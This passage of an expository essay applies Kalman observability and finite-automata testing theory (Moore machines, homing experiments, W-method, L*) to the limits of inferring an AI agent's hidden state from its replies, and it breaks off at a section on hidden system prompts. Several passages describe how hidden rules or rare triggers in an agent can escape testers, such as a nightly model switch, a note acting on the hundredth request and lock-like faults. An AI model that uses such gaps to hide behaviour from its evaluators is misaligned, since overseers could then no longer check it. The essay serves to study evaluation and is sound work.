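The factor s − 2, which belongs to the growing mode, cancels, leaving a stable system with two state variables. An engineer who built a minimal realisation from the impulse response would get the same two-variable system. In the original system, a unit pulse at time 0 brings x₁ to about 32 million by time 10, when the output is about 0.00002.

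Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed mistakes of this kind for many inaccurate stability analyses. Kalman also criticised design methods that cancel factors on purpose, because they disconnect the unwanted behaviour from the output without controlling it. A company could do much the same to an agent that keeps bringing up an abandoned plan, by filtering those remarks out of its replies. Testers who read only the replies would no longer find the plan, but it would still be in the agent's memory and might still affect which tools the agent calls.

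### Does unobservable state matter?

It may seem that whatever complete testing misses can't matter for predicting what an agent will do. The argument is that a tester needs to know only about differences that show in the agent's behaviour, and each of these differences is visible to some test.

The claim about prediction follows from the definition of state if the agent's later use involves the same inputs and outputs as the tests, but often it doesn't. A tester may be forbidden to send invoices that customers will send, or may see replies but not payments. Someone else may also later change a part of the state that the tester can't reach. In all these cases, state that is unobservable during the test can affect what the agent does afterwards.

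The claim that some test will show every difference is also true by definition, but only if the tester has the right model of the system. In Kalman's Example 7, an engineer uses an analogue computer, which represents each variable by a voltage, to simulate a system with an unstable, unobservable part. Electrical noise disturbs that part, and the instability magnifies the disturbance. The output shows nothing unusual while the machine remains exactly linear, but the machine stops working once the voltages exceed its linear range. If the disturbance starts at a millionth of a volt and grows at the rate in Example 8, it passes 10 volts after about eight units of time.

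The breakdown is itself an output, so a longer test would have revealed the unstable part. The variable was unobservable in the linear model but observable in the real machine. This answers the objection to the argument's premise, but it also means that nobody can safely ignore a variable just because a model classifies it as unobservable. Similarly, the agent's unread log has no effect on its work for thousands of tasks, until the log fills the disk and the agent can no longer save its files.

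The weakest step is from "some test" to "complete testing". Some test would show any given difference in behaviour, but the tests somebody actually ran may not show every difference. A thousand readings would reveal a system that breaks the pattern 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 at the thousandth output, but not one that breaks it at the thousand-and-first. Because the break could always come later, complete testing would never end without a bound on the size of the state.

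Even a long series of tests can miss something simple if the timing is unlucky. Kalman warned that sampling at regular intervals can make an observable system unobservable when the interval matches one of the system's own cycles. For example, if an agent's software switches to a cheaper model every night, a tester who runs the same checks at noon each day could go years without noticing.

The argument correctly describes what a tester needs to know, but it doesn't show that any particular set of tests was enough. To show that, the tester would need a bound on the state and tests that cover every possibility within that bound, using the same inputs and outputs as the agent's later work.

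### What this means for beliefs and goals

Even perfect testing cannot determine the choice of coordinates. In the two models of the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, one state contains a forecast and the other a memory, but no test from outside could show which model is in the box. A tester can establish only what all minimal realisations have in common. Here, that includes the number of state variables, the system's response to every input, and the factors by which the two modes change at each step, which are about 1.618 and −0.618.

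Claims about an agent's beliefs or goals can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an assistant asks for approval whenever an invoice exceeds £5,000. One observer says it believes the manager wants to check large payments, and another says its goal is to avoid blame. These descriptions might predict different actions if the manager announced that she no longer wanted to check anything, since an assistant that wanted to avoid blame might keep asking. If so, they describe distinguishable states, and the tester can try to tell them apart by making the announcement. But if no permitted input would ever lead to different predictions, the observers are describing the same state in different coordinates, and more transcripts won't settle their disagreement.

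Behaviour can completely settle what an agent believes if having a belief just means being disposed to act in certain ways, but the tester has to look inside the agent if it means having a particular kind of internal representation. The minimal model won't help much with that, because the uniqueness theorem applies only between minimal realisations. A real agent probably carries far more state than its behaviour requires, including old messages, duplicate notes and unread logs, so its actual contents may look nothing like the smallest model that predicts its behaviour.

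The choice of encoding can also affect behaviour once a machine reaches its limits. One system might store the number 5 and output it forever. Another might store a number that starts at 5 and doubles at every step, and output that number divided by 2, then 4, then 8 and so on. The outputs are identical, but after about a thousand steps the second number is too large for a computer's usual number format. Kalman noted that, when a system's rules change over time, a stable and an unstable realisation can have the same impulse response. In an agent, a 20-word note and a 2,000-word note may have the same effect on every reply until the context window is nearly full. The longer note makes the software compact the conversation sooner, and the agent may lose a detail that it would otherwise have kept.

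## Finite machines: finding the state by experiment

Much of an agent's state is discrete. For example, a file is open or closed, and a note is either in the memory store or not. Automata theory treats such systems as finite machines. A finite machine has a limited number of states, and a table gives the output and next state for each combination of state and input. Here the tester knows the whole table but not the current state, which is a much easier problem than testing a machine whose table or size is unknown. The classical results also assume that the machine is deterministic, so the same input in the same state always has the same effect.

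### Merging histories that have the same future

Suppose an assistant alerts a shop's owner to every third refund request. Its software keeps a tally of requests that runs from 0 to 5 and then returns to 0, and the assistant sends an alert if the tally is 2 or 5 when a request arrives. This machine has six states, one for each tally, but three would produce the same alerts.

The reason is Nerode equivalence, named after the mathematician Anil Nerode. Two histories are equivalent if every possible continuation gives the same outputs after both. A history of two refund requests is equivalent to a history of five, because in both cases the next request triggers an alert, and so does every third request after that. Other questions make no difference. Every history therefore belongs to one of three classes, depending on whether the next alert is one, two or three refund requests away.

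These classes can serve as the states of a new machine. If two histories have the same future, they still have the same future after one more identical input, so each input takes a whole class to a single class. No machine with fewer states can reproduce the behaviour. A machine with two states would be in the same state after two of the three histories "no requests", "one request" and "two requests", so it would send its next alert at the wrong time after at least one of them. The Hankel matrix led to the same rule, since two pasts with identical rows could share a state. Weighted sums could reduce the number of states further there, but finite machines don't have them.

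Nerode's idea assumes that every history begins in the same starting state. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, drop this assumption and compare states instead of histories. They prove that merging all indistinguishable states gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour, known as the reduced machine, and that it is unique except for the names of its states.

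Anyone with the table can find the states to merge by repeated splitting. In the refund example, tallies 2 and 5 lead to an alert at the next request and the other four don't, so the first round splits the tallies into two groups. Of those four, tallies 1 and 4 move to an alerting tally and tallies 0 and 3 don't, so that group splits too. Another round splits nothing, which leaves three pairs to merge. As in Kalman's rank test, once a round changes nothing, no later round will. Sandberg (2005), in *Homing and Synchronizing Sequences*, uses this argument to show that for any two states of a reduced machine with n states, some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs tells them apart.

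E. F. Moore had proved a version of the uniqueness result in 1956. He considered all the machines that no single experiment can tell apart from a given one, and showed that exactly one has the fewest states, again apart from renaming the states. Kalman wrote that this theorem and his own, on minimal realisations, concern "the same abstract facts". Moore's indistinguishable machines correspond to Kalman's alternative realisations, and a pair of indistinguishable states to two states whose difference is unobservable.

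Moore's theorem requires the machine to be strongly connected, meaning that inputs can take it from any state to any other. Kalman matched this condition to reachability. Many agents don't meet it. For example, if an agent deletes a note after greeting one visitor in French, and visitors can't write to its memory, no later message from a visitor will restore the note.

### A starting state that no experiment can find

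In a linear system, if each pair of states can be told apart by some test, then n readings under any inputs determine the starting state. Moore showed that this does not always hold for finite machines, using a machine with four states and two inputs, a and b. The tester can see the output of the present state before sending an input.

| Present state | Output | Next state after a | Next state after b |
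|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For each pair of states, some test distinguishes the two. State 4 is the only state with output 1, so its output identifies it before any input is given. Input a distinguishes state 1 from state 2 because it takes them to states 4 and 1, which have different outputs. Input b distinguishes state 1 from state 3 because it takes them to states 3 and 4. Either input distinguishes state 2 from state 3.

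Now suppose the first output is 0, so the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3. If the tester sends a, states 1 and 3 both move to state 4, and no later output can show which of them the machine started in. If the tester sends b, states 1 and 2 both move to state 3. Every experiment has to begin with a or b, so each one destroys information that another could have revealed. If the machine starts in state 2 and the tester sends a, the next output is 0, which only a start in state 2 could have produced. But if it starts in state 1, no experiment can show this. The machine is strongly connected, so the tester can bring it back to state 1 later, but that doesn't reveal where it began.

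An office assistant could have the same problem. Suppose it keeps one of three files, A, B or C, open at a time. When a user asks for the file that is open, it replies "already open". When a user asks for a different file, it switches to that file and replies "opened". A tester who asks for B and reads "opened" knows that A or C was open before, but can no longer find out which. *Computational universes* describes what may be the simplest machine with this problem. It also has three states and three inputs, and each input takes it to the state with the same number.

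Physicists took an interest because in quantum mechanics, too, measuring one property of a particle can rule out measuring another, a feature known as complementarity. According to Svozil (2018), in *Finite automata models of quantized systems*, Moore was trying to formalise this feature. His machine, however, involves no quantum physics or chance. A tester with a complete description of the machine and perfect readings still can't find the starting state.

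### Finding the final state instead

The same tester can find out which state Moore's machine is in at the end of a test by sending one input, a. If the first output was 0, a next output of 1 means the machine is now in state 4, and a next output of 0 means it is in state 1. If the first output was 1, the machine has moved from state 4 to state 2. No number of inputs would determine the starting state, however, so in the terms used for linear systems, the machine is reconstructible but not observable.

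In automata theory, a distinguishing experiment finds the machine's state at the start of the experiment, and a homing experiment finds its state at the end. Every distinguishing experiment is also a homing experiment, because a tester who knows the starting state and the inputs can use the transition table to work out the final state.

Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, give a small machine that does have a distinguishing experiment. It can be pictured as an assistant that takes reports through three stages, drafting, checking and sent. The question "Are you checking a report?" leaves the stage unchanged and gets a yes only during checking. The instruction "next step" moves the assistant on by one stage, and the reply is "done" from drafting or checking and "new report started" from sent. A tester who sends the question and then the instruction gets "no, done" from drafting, "yes,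 done" from checking and "no, new report started" from sent, so the replies identify the starting stage. The test also changes the stage, so a tester who forgot to allow for this would be wrong about the current one.

Lee and Yannakakis compare such an experiment with a status message, a special input that makes a machine output its current state and stay in it. Opening an agent's memory store works like a status message, but asking the agent in the chat what its notes say does not, because the answer may be wrong and the question changes the state.

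Some reduced machines, such as Moore's, have no distinguishing experiment, but every reduced machine has a homing experiment. To carry one out, the tester lists all the states the machine might be in, picks two, and sends an input sequence that gives different outputs from them. Such a sequence exists because the machine is reduced. The tester then crosses out every state that doesn't fit the observed output and uses the table to replace each remaining state with the one the inputs lead to. Each round removes at least one of the two chosen states, so one state is left after at most n − 1 rounds.

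The refund assistant, in its reduced form, has three states. Before the test, the next alert may be one, two or three requests away. The tester sends a refund request, and no alert follows. This rules out the first possibility, so the next alert is now one or two requests away. The tester sends a second request. If an alert follows, the next one is three requests away. If not, it is one request away.

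Homing succeeds where distinguishing fails because merging states does not stop the tester from finding the machine's present state. When input a takes states 1 and 3 of Moore's machine to state 4, the tester can no longer tell which of the two the machine was in, but fewer possible present states remain.

### How long the experiments take

The procedure above is adaptive because the tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. A preset experiment fixes the whole sequence of inputs in advance. Ginsburg proved in *On the Length of the Smallest Uniform Experiment Which Distinguishes the Terminal States of a Machine* that every reduced machine also has a preset homing experiment. His simplest bound on its length was n(2n − 1)(n − 1)/6 inputs, or 285 for a machine with ten states, and he lowered it to slightly less than n². Sandberg reports that T. N. Hibbard later reduced the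 bound to n(n − 1)/2, or 45 inputs for ten states. This bound can't be lowered for reduced machines in general, because for every n some machine needs that many inputs.

Finding the starting state is much harder. Lee and Yannakakis (1994), in *Testing finite-state machines*, proved that deciding whether a machine has a preset distinguishing experiment is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody has found a fast general method for any of them. For some machines, the shortest preset distinguishing experiment is exponentially long. For adaptive experiments, however, they found a fast method for deciding whether one exists, and when one does, it needs at most n(n − 1)/2 inputs for a machine with n states.

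| Experiment | State it finds | Does every reduced machine have one? | Inputs needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset distinguishing | Starting | No | Exponentially many in n |
| Adaptive distinguishing | Starting | No | n(n − 1)/2 |
| Preset homing | Final | Yes | n(n − 1)/2 |

These bounds can be very large even for an agent with little memory. Twenty independent yes-or-no settings give 1,048,576 states, and n(n − 1)/2 is then about 5.5 × 10¹¹ inputs, which would take more than 17 years at a thousand inputs per second. But if the tester can read each setting with one question that doesn't change the others, 20 questions are enough. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how long a test must be, and a tester who knows how the agent's software organises its memory may need far fewer inputs than the bound.

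The results also depend on which inputs the tester is allowed to send, because a machine is reduced with respect to a particular set of inputs. If the tester is not allowed to send large invoices, the two office assistants may count as a single state, and a homing experiment will then end successfully without distinguishing them.

Random failures weaken the guarantee further. Suppose the refund assistant randomly fails to send one alert in ten, while its tally advances as usual, and the tester initially considers the three states equally likely. If the assistant were reliable, two requests without an alert would make the tester certain that the next request would trigger one. Now the probability that an alert is due is only about 83%, because the assistant may have missed one. If the next request does produce an alert, the tester knows the state exactly again, provided the assistant never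 sends an alert at the wrong time.

Planning tests for such machines is harder too. In *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, Yannakakis treats testing as a game in which the tester chooses the inputs and an opponent chooses whatever the tester can't control. If the opponent makes the worst possible choices for the tester, deciding whether an adaptive tester can always win is EXPTIME-complete, so the time required grows exponentially in the worst cases. The complexities are similar if the opponent's choices are random. Testing a language model that draws its replies at random is one of these harder problems, even when the tester knows all the probabilities.

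### Resets and forks

Moore's difficulty arises because the tester has one machine and can start from the unknown state only once. With two copies in the same state, the tester can send input a to one copy and input b to the other. If the first output was 0, the outputs after a and b are 1 and 0 from state 1, 0 and 0 from state 2, and 1 and 1 from state 3, so the tester can identify the starting state.

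This works for every reduced machine. Lee and Yannakakis note that at most n − 1 input sequences, each with at most n − 1 inputs, together distinguish all n states. A tester with n − 1 copies can run each sequence on a fresh copy. For the assistant with three files, two copies are enough. The tester asks one for file A and the other for file B, and if both reply "opened", the open file was C. If the tester leaves an extra copy untouched, it stays in the starting state, so the tester can predict what it will do next.

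A reset gives the tester less, because it erases the state they wanted to identify and so helps only if they can recreate it. If the machine reached that state from the reset state through inputs the tester can repeat, they can reset it, repeat those inputs and send a, then reset it, repeat the inputs again and send b. With an agent, this fails if some of the earlier messages came from another person whose conversation the tester can't see. Forking avoids both this problem and that of random replies, because the tester doesn't have to repeat the agent's history.

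Ordinary inputs can reset a machine that has no reset button. Sandberg calls an input sequence synchronising if it takes a machine to the same state wherever it started. In his example from robotics, two walls push a part from several directions in turn until it lies in a known position, so the factory doesn't need a sensor. "Open file B" is synchronising for the assistant with three files. Not every machine has such a sequence. Sandberg describes one with four states, arranged in a square, in which every input takes opposite corners to opposite corners. No sequence can take two opposite corners to the same state, but two inputs are still enough for a homing experiment.

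Frequent resets can also hide behaviour. Hierons warns in *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine* that resets may make testing more expensive and less effective. For example, an agent may have a note to forward a file on the hundredth request. If resetting the agent also sets its request counter back to zero, a tester who resets it after every ten requests will never see it forward the file, however many requests they send.

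An agent's operator can usually make the copies that Moore's tester lacked. Svozil points out that copying removes complementarity from finite machines, and that Moore already knew this. Quantum theory forbids a general method for copying the unknown state of a particle, but an agent's state consists of text, files and numbers on a server, which the operator can copy without understanding them.

A copy of the agent has to include its memory store and tools as well as the conversation. Two forks that share a real bank account can affect each other through its balance, and a payment by either one spends real money. The operator therefore has to give each fork its own copy of the relevant files and accounts, or replace the outside services with simulations.

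Forks also help when replies are random, because a tester can draw thousands of samples from the same state. Researchers have forked conversations with language models to check whether a model sticks to a secret it has supposedly chosen.

A member of the public who has only a chat window can do none of this unless the operator offers a way to copy the agent. The starting state may be impossible for that tester to find, even though the operator could find it with a few copies.

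### Which state a tester needs

A homing experiment finds an agent's present state, which is all we need to predict what it will do next. If we know that the assistant has file B open now, we don't need to know which file it had open this morning. Homing is therefore often enough for a single running agent, so Moore's result is less discouraging than it first appears.

Sometimes the starting state matters. An investigator who wants to know why an agent made a payment last Tuesday needs to know its state at the time, which later tests may not recover. A test can also change the behaviour it was meant to predict. If a tester's question makes the agent greet them in French and delete the note, the homing experiment correctly shows that the note is gone. That result helps predict this agent's next greeting, but not the greetings of a thousand other copies that still have the note.

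A company that sells an agent usually cares about those other copies, which are all still in the starting state. If it has a thousand copies in the same state, it can spare a few for testing, and Moore's obstacle no longer applies.

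## How many tests are enough when the machine is unknown

A homing experiment works because the tester already has the machine's table. Someone testing a commercial agent usually has no table and must infer how the agent will behave from its replies alone. No finite set of tests can establish this unless the tester also knows something about the machine's size.

Suppose machine A passes a set of tests, each starting from a reset, and the longest test has T inputs. Machine B consists of a copy of A and a counter. For the first T inputs after a reset, B gives the same outputs as A, and from then on it gives different ones. B therefore passes the same tests, but the two machines aren't equivalent. If A has n states, B needs at most n(T + 1), one for each combination of A's state and a count from 0 to T. The proof also works if the tester never resets the machine, with T as the total number of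 inputs.

B doesn't need much memory, since counting to a million takes 20 bits, about as much as three letters of text. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a light that one button turns on and another turns off. After an hour of pressing buttons, most people would conclude that the machine has two states, but it might do something else when somebody presses "on" four times in a row.

### What a bound on the number of states buys

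Suppose the tester has a specification with n states and knows that the black box has at most m states. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently found a finite list of tests for this case, now called the W-method. If the black box passes them all, it gives the same outputs as the specification for every input sequence, including those that nobody tried.

Each test starts from a reset and joins three pieces:

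- a sequence that takes the specification to one of its states, with or without one more input to try a transition from there
- any sequence of up to m − n further inputs
- a sequence from a set W, chosen so that W as a whole distinguishes every pair of the specification's states.

The middle piece deals with extra states. If the box passes the tests, W sorts its states into at least n groups. Chow (1978) proved in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* that allowing one more arbitrary input before applying W produces at least one more group, unless each state already has its own. After m − n such inputs there are m groups, so each state has its own, and the tests show exactly where each transition leads.

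Soucha (2019), in *Testing and Active Learning of Resettable Finite-State Machines*, explains extra states with a turnstile that should let one person through after at least one coin. An assistant could follow the same rule by paying one invoice after at least one approval. It has two states, "approved" and "not approved", and two inputs, "approve" and "pay". The input "pay" tells the states apart, so W needs nothing else. If the assistant has at most two states, three tests are enough:

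- pay, pay
- approve, pay, pay
- approve, approve, pay.

Suppose the assistant has a fault that makes it count approvals, up to two, so that two approvals in a row let it pay two invoices. This version has three states and passes all three tests. A tester who allows for one extra state must run six tests, including "approve, approve, pay, pay", which exposes the fault. The number of tests doubles with each further state, reaching about three million for 20 extra states.

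Each extra state doubles the list because this assistant has two inputs; with p inputs, it would multiply the list by p. In *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, Larrauri and Bloem (2022) give the general bound for e extra states, a number of tests proportional to n²pᵉ⁺¹. One factor of n comes from the states the tester has to visit, and the other from the sequences in W, which number at most n − 1. The remaining factor, pᵉ⁺¹, counts the arbitrary sequences in between. Later methods often need fewer tests in practice, but none improves on this bound in the worst case.

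Chow tried the method with pencil and paper on a process-control module with five states and four inputs. It required 48 tests, which revealed a subtle error that a tester could have missed even after trying every transition. He assumed there were no extra states. Allowing for ten would have multiplied the number of tests by 4¹⁰, to about 50 million.

Chow left the choice of m, the bound on the box's number of states, to human judgement. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, write that there is typically "no sensible way" to put a small bound on a black box, since each extra yes-or-no variable can double its number of states. They propose assuming instead that every state of the box is within k inputs of a point the tester can reach by following the specification. Under that assumption, with ten inputs and k = 2, the W-method's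 tests for two extra states catch every fault even if the box has about a hundred times as many states as the specification.

This assumption is reasonable for an agent whose hidden notes take effect within a message or two of some ordinary request. It fails if the notes take effect only after a long, exact sequence of messages.

### A lock with a million combinations

A lock with ten buttons that opens after six correct presses in a row has seven states, one for each number of correct presses from none to six. Its output is "closed" until it opens. Only one of the 10⁶ possible six-press sequences opens it, so a tester who has tried 10,000 different sequences without success has ruled out 1% of them.

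Moore introduced combination-lock machines in 1956. Even a tester who knows everything about the lock except its combination can't do better than trying the sequences one by one. Yannakakis shows that a lock can also be attached to a machine that otherwise works perfectly. A six-press lock adds about six states to the machine and multiplies the number of tests by a million. Any method that guarantees to find every fault must try the combinations, so the W-method can't avoid its exponential factor.

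Random testing doesn't avoid the problem. Lee and Yannakakis warn that a random walk through a machine can get trapped in one part of it and take exponentially long to reach a fault elsewhere.

For an agent, the number of inputs is a problem even without extra states. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10³⁰ possible six-token messages, and the W-method would have to try each of them in every state. In practice, testers group messages into a few kinds and try one or two of each.

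*Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) shows that a finite set of representative inputs can stand for all the others if the tester has a complete list of the conditions on which the machine's behaviour depends. For a rule about invoices above £5,000, a few amounts on either side of the threshold would be enough. But the tester gets that list by analysing the program's code, which goes beyond a black-box test. An agent's conditions may be in its notes, its system prompt or its weights, and an outside tester who doesn't know about the threshold might send only small invoices.

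### Learning the table from scratch

The W-method checks a machine against a specification that the tester already has. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, builds a specification from the answers to two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks for the machine's response to a chosen sequence of inputs, which is an ordinary test from a reset. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete guessed machine and asks whether it is right. If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a sequence on which the guess and the real machine differ.

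L* keeps its results in a table with histories as rows and continuations as columns, much like a Hankel matrix. Take the assistant that alerts a shop's owner to every third refund request. L* begins with one column, which records whether the next request triggers an alert. It doesn't after no requests, and it doesn't after one. The two rows match, so L* guesses a machine with a single state that never sends alerts. The equivalence query returns a counterexample of three requests. L* adds rows for two and three requests, and finds that zero and one, which looked alike, lead to different rows after one more request. It therefore adds a second column:

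| Requests so far | Alert at the next request? | Alert at the one after? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No |
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No |

The rows for zero and three are now identical, which leaves three states. L* builds a machine that sends an alert at every third request, and this time the machine is correct.

Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so a machine with n states needs at most n guesses. *Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic* (2025) restates Angluin's theorem that the L\* algorithm's running time is polynomial in n and in the length of the longest counterexample. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the algorithm.

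This seems to contradict the lock example, where a machine with only seven states needs a million tests. When L* is run on the lock, its first few tests all return "closed", so its first hypothesis is a machine that never opens. The equivalence query then returns a counterexample that contains the combination. L* is fast because its query count excludes the work of finding that counterexample, which the tester of a black box has to do. Larrauri and Bloem call equivalence oracles "largely impossible to obtain" for black-box systems.

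*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes a common substitute for the equivalence queries in L*: treat the learner's guess as a specification and run conformance tests, such as the W-method's, on the machine. Passing these tests shows that the guess is correct only if the machine has at most m states, where m is a bound the tester assumes. L* also needs a reliable reset before each query, though Yannakakis notes that Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found a randomised version that works without one.

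### Random tests in place of the oracle

Another substitute is to test the guess on randomly chosen inputs. Suppose a tester draws 299 input sequences independently from some distribution, and the guess gives the right output for all of them. If the guess were wrong on more than 1% of sequences in that distribution, it would pass all 299 tests less than 5% of the time. The tester can be 95% confident that the guess's error rate is at most 1%. In general, showing with confidence 1 − δ that the error rate is at most ε takes about ln(1/δ)/ε tests. L* may make several guesses, so the tester has to run more tests on each later one to keep the overall risk of accepting a bad guess at δ.

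Computer scientists call such a guess "probably approximately correct". Finding one requires no bound on the number of states. The delayed-difference proof still holds, because the guarantee allows errors and covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. The guess that the lock never opens is wrong for one combination in a million, so it would pass 299 random tests with a probability of 99.97%. It is correct to within 1% on random inputs, but wrong every time somebody who knows the combination enters it.

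A company could draw its tests from the agent's real traffic, and the guarantee would cover ordinary use for as long as the traffic stayed the same. It wouldn't cover an attacker who picks messages deliberately. A 1% error rate also doesn't measure how serious each error is.

### How much the outputs can tell

Every method also needs a minimum amount of output. A test that returns L bits has at most 2ᴸ possible outputs, so it can distinguish at most 2ᴸ states. Choosing each input based on earlier outputs doesn't raise this limit, because the same outputs always lead to the same inputs. Ten yes-or-no answers can therefore distinguish at most 1,024 states. If an agent has 1,000 independent yes-or-no settings, and each affects its behaviour, the tester needs at least 1,000 yes-or-no answers to learn them all.

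An agent that writes text can easily exceed this minimum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 500-token reply can carry up to 8,300 bits. A single reply could in principle reveal all 1,000 settings, if the agent listed them accurately.

However, the minimum can be far too low. Twenty bits are enough to number the lock's million combinations, so the counting bound for finding the right one is only 20 yes-or-no answers. But almost every attempt produces the answer "closed", which the tester already expected, so the first attempt yields only about 0.00002 bits of information on average.

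### When the replies are random

So far the same inputs have always produced the same outputs. Suppose instead that an agent says yes to a question half the time in one state and 55% of the time in another. The tester knows both rates and wants to identify the agent's state with at most a 5% chance of error, whichever state it is in.

They run the question n times from the same state and set a cut-off halfway between the rates, at 52.5%. The proportion of yes answers has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. To keep both error rates at 5%, the cut-off has to lie 1.645 standard deviations from each rate:

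0.025 = 1.645 × 0.5/√n

This gives n ≈ 1,080. Halving the difference between the rates would quadruple the number of runs needed. If one state never produces a certain action and another produces it once in a thousand runs, the tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

These numbers apply to a single question. If each of Chow's 48 tests needed 1,080 runs, the total would be about 52,000 runs, and more if the 5% had to cover the whole list instead of each test.

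Random replies can also lead a tester to dismiss an odd result as noise. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) took machines whose answers were sometimes wrong and tried to learn them with the version of L* that uses random tests. The algorithm worked well when the errors were random, but poorly when they were structured, such as when a counter governed them. An agent's hidden rule is a structured exception, so a method that is good at removing noise won't necessarily recover the rule.

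### Why a thousand turns are not a thousand runs

The calculation assumes independent runs. Asking the question 1,080 times in one conversation can violate this assumption, because each answer enters the context and can influence the next. In the extreme case, the agent picks its first answer at random and then repeats it to stay consistent. The 1,080 answers then provide only one independent observation, and if the first answer is yes, the tester will wrongly conclude with high confidence that the agent always says yes.

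Partial dependence between answers also increases the number of tests needed. Suppose the tester asks 20 questions per conversation, and any two answers in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size required for independent answers by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7. The tester then needs about 7,200 answers, from about 360 conversations. This correction assumes that the questions don't change the yes rate, but a long run of identical questions may put the agent in a different state.

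Resets and forks solve the problem if they restore everything that affects the answer, including stored memory.

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating More with Less* that running a coding agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems, cost $225, or 45 cents a task. At that price, 1,080 fresh runs of one task would cost about $490, which many companies could afford, but a million attempts at a lock would cost $450,000.

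Asgari and colleagues cut the cost of testing to $47 by choosing 100 varied tasks, and still estimated the agent's success rate to within 0.8 percentage points. A small sample works well here because a success rate is an average. A rare hidden rule barely changes the average, so a tester could estimate the rate accurately without triggering the rule.

### Automata learned from language models and agents

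Researchers have begun to apply automata learning to language models. *L*LM* (2024) extracts a finite machine for a task by putting membership queries to a model that has read a description of the task. The model may answer yes, no or "unsure", and the experiments with L* count "unsure" as no. The method treats the model as a teacher that may be mistaken, and it recovers the model's account of the task rather than the state of an agent at work.

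Work on agents has mostly used recorded runs instead of chosen queries. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built machines from twelve public datasets of agents that repair software, browse the web or serve customers. The machines have only 7–43 states and fit new runs almost perfectly. On the eight datasets with real runs and recorded outcomes, features drawn from the machines helped predict which runs would fail. In the best case, the predictor ranked a failing run as more likely to fail than a successful one 94% of the time.

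The method gives each kind of action one state, plus one for the start, so the number of states depends on how the researchers classify actions. Finding a few dozen states therefore doesn't show that these agents have only that many. The state of a machine built this way records only the latest action. For the refund assistant, the machine would have a single state for "refund request", followed by an alert a third of the time, and would not record the count that makes the alerts predictable. In the data, knowing the latest action reduced uncertainty about the next one by 51–68%, leaving 32–49% unexplained.

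The nearly perfect fit is also a weaker result than it sounds, because it measures how many of an agent's steps the machine allows, and a machine that allows several next steps can fit a run without predicting it. Cho and colleagues found that one machine built from the runs of four different language models fitted all four perfectly. They take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the pattern of actions more than the choice of language model does.

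They also say that their method can't recover the machine that generated the runs, because recorded runs can't establish what an agent wouldn't do. They give a sample size for the simpler machine they build. For a software-repair agent with 51 transitions, each appearing in at least 1% of runs, 693 independent runs give a 95% chance of seeing them all. Dependence between runs raised the number needed by about 11% on average. A transition that occurs in one run in 10,000 falls outside this guarantee, and the method usually discards any transition it has seen only once. This keeps the machine simpler, but it may discard the behaviour a tester is looking for, such as a single unexplained payment.

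In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) come closer to Nerode's idea by merging histories that have statistically similar futures. Their algorithm can therefore separate two states even when the latest action is the same in both. They learned models of a security-testing agent on 12 tasks, with 20 runs of each, and used them to explain the agent's strategies and to guide weaker models. Twenty runs can show an agent's main habits, but a behaviour that occurs in one run out of 20 on average has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of them.

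## Context windows and hidden system prompts

Any text in a language model's context window that the tester can't see is hidden state. *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2025) shows that some of this text stops affecting replies without any intervention, while the rest can affect them for as long as the conversation lasts. The paper starts from the sliding window of tokens described in its first version, from 2024.

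### Visible text pushes out hidden text

The window holds c tokens, and the equations look much like Kalman's:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + bu(t)

y(t) = φ(x(t))

u(t) = π(y(t))

The state x is the list of tokens in the window. The function φ is the language model, which gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, and π uses those scores to choose one token, u. The matrix A shifts the window by one token, and b adds u. The input u is therefore the model's latest output, which the user can read.

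Suppose the window holds four tokens and starts with A B C D, which the tester can't see. The model then writes E, F, G and H.

| Tokens written | Window | What the tester knows of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A B C D | Nothing |
| 1 | B C D E | E |
| 2 | C D E F | E F |
| 3 | D E F G | E F G |
| 4 | E F G H | All of it |

The theorem by Liu and colleagues generalises this table. After t steps the tester knows the last t tokens in the window, and after c steps they know the whole state. The system is therefore reconstructible, although the tester may never learn A B C D from the transcript. Sontag's system loses its starting state in the same way, but after one step, when its state becomes zero.

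The proof assumes nothing about φ, so the theorem holds for an excellent model and for one that writes gibberish. Liu and colleagues state the theorem for models that always choose the same token from the same scores, but the proof also works when the software draws tokens at random, because the tester can see which token it drew.

A tester who wrote the starting text knows the model's state from the beginning. On this basis, Liu and colleagues call current language models observable as long as they have no hidden prompt. Their claim covers only models whose context windows contain nothing hidden.

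Even when the theorem applies, a tester may have to wait a long time. A model that writes 100 tokens per second would take almost three hours to fill a window of a million tokens. Agent software often summarises a long conversation before the window is full, and the theorem doesn't cover this case. If the tester can't read the summary, it adds new hidden text to the window.

### A prompt that stays in the window

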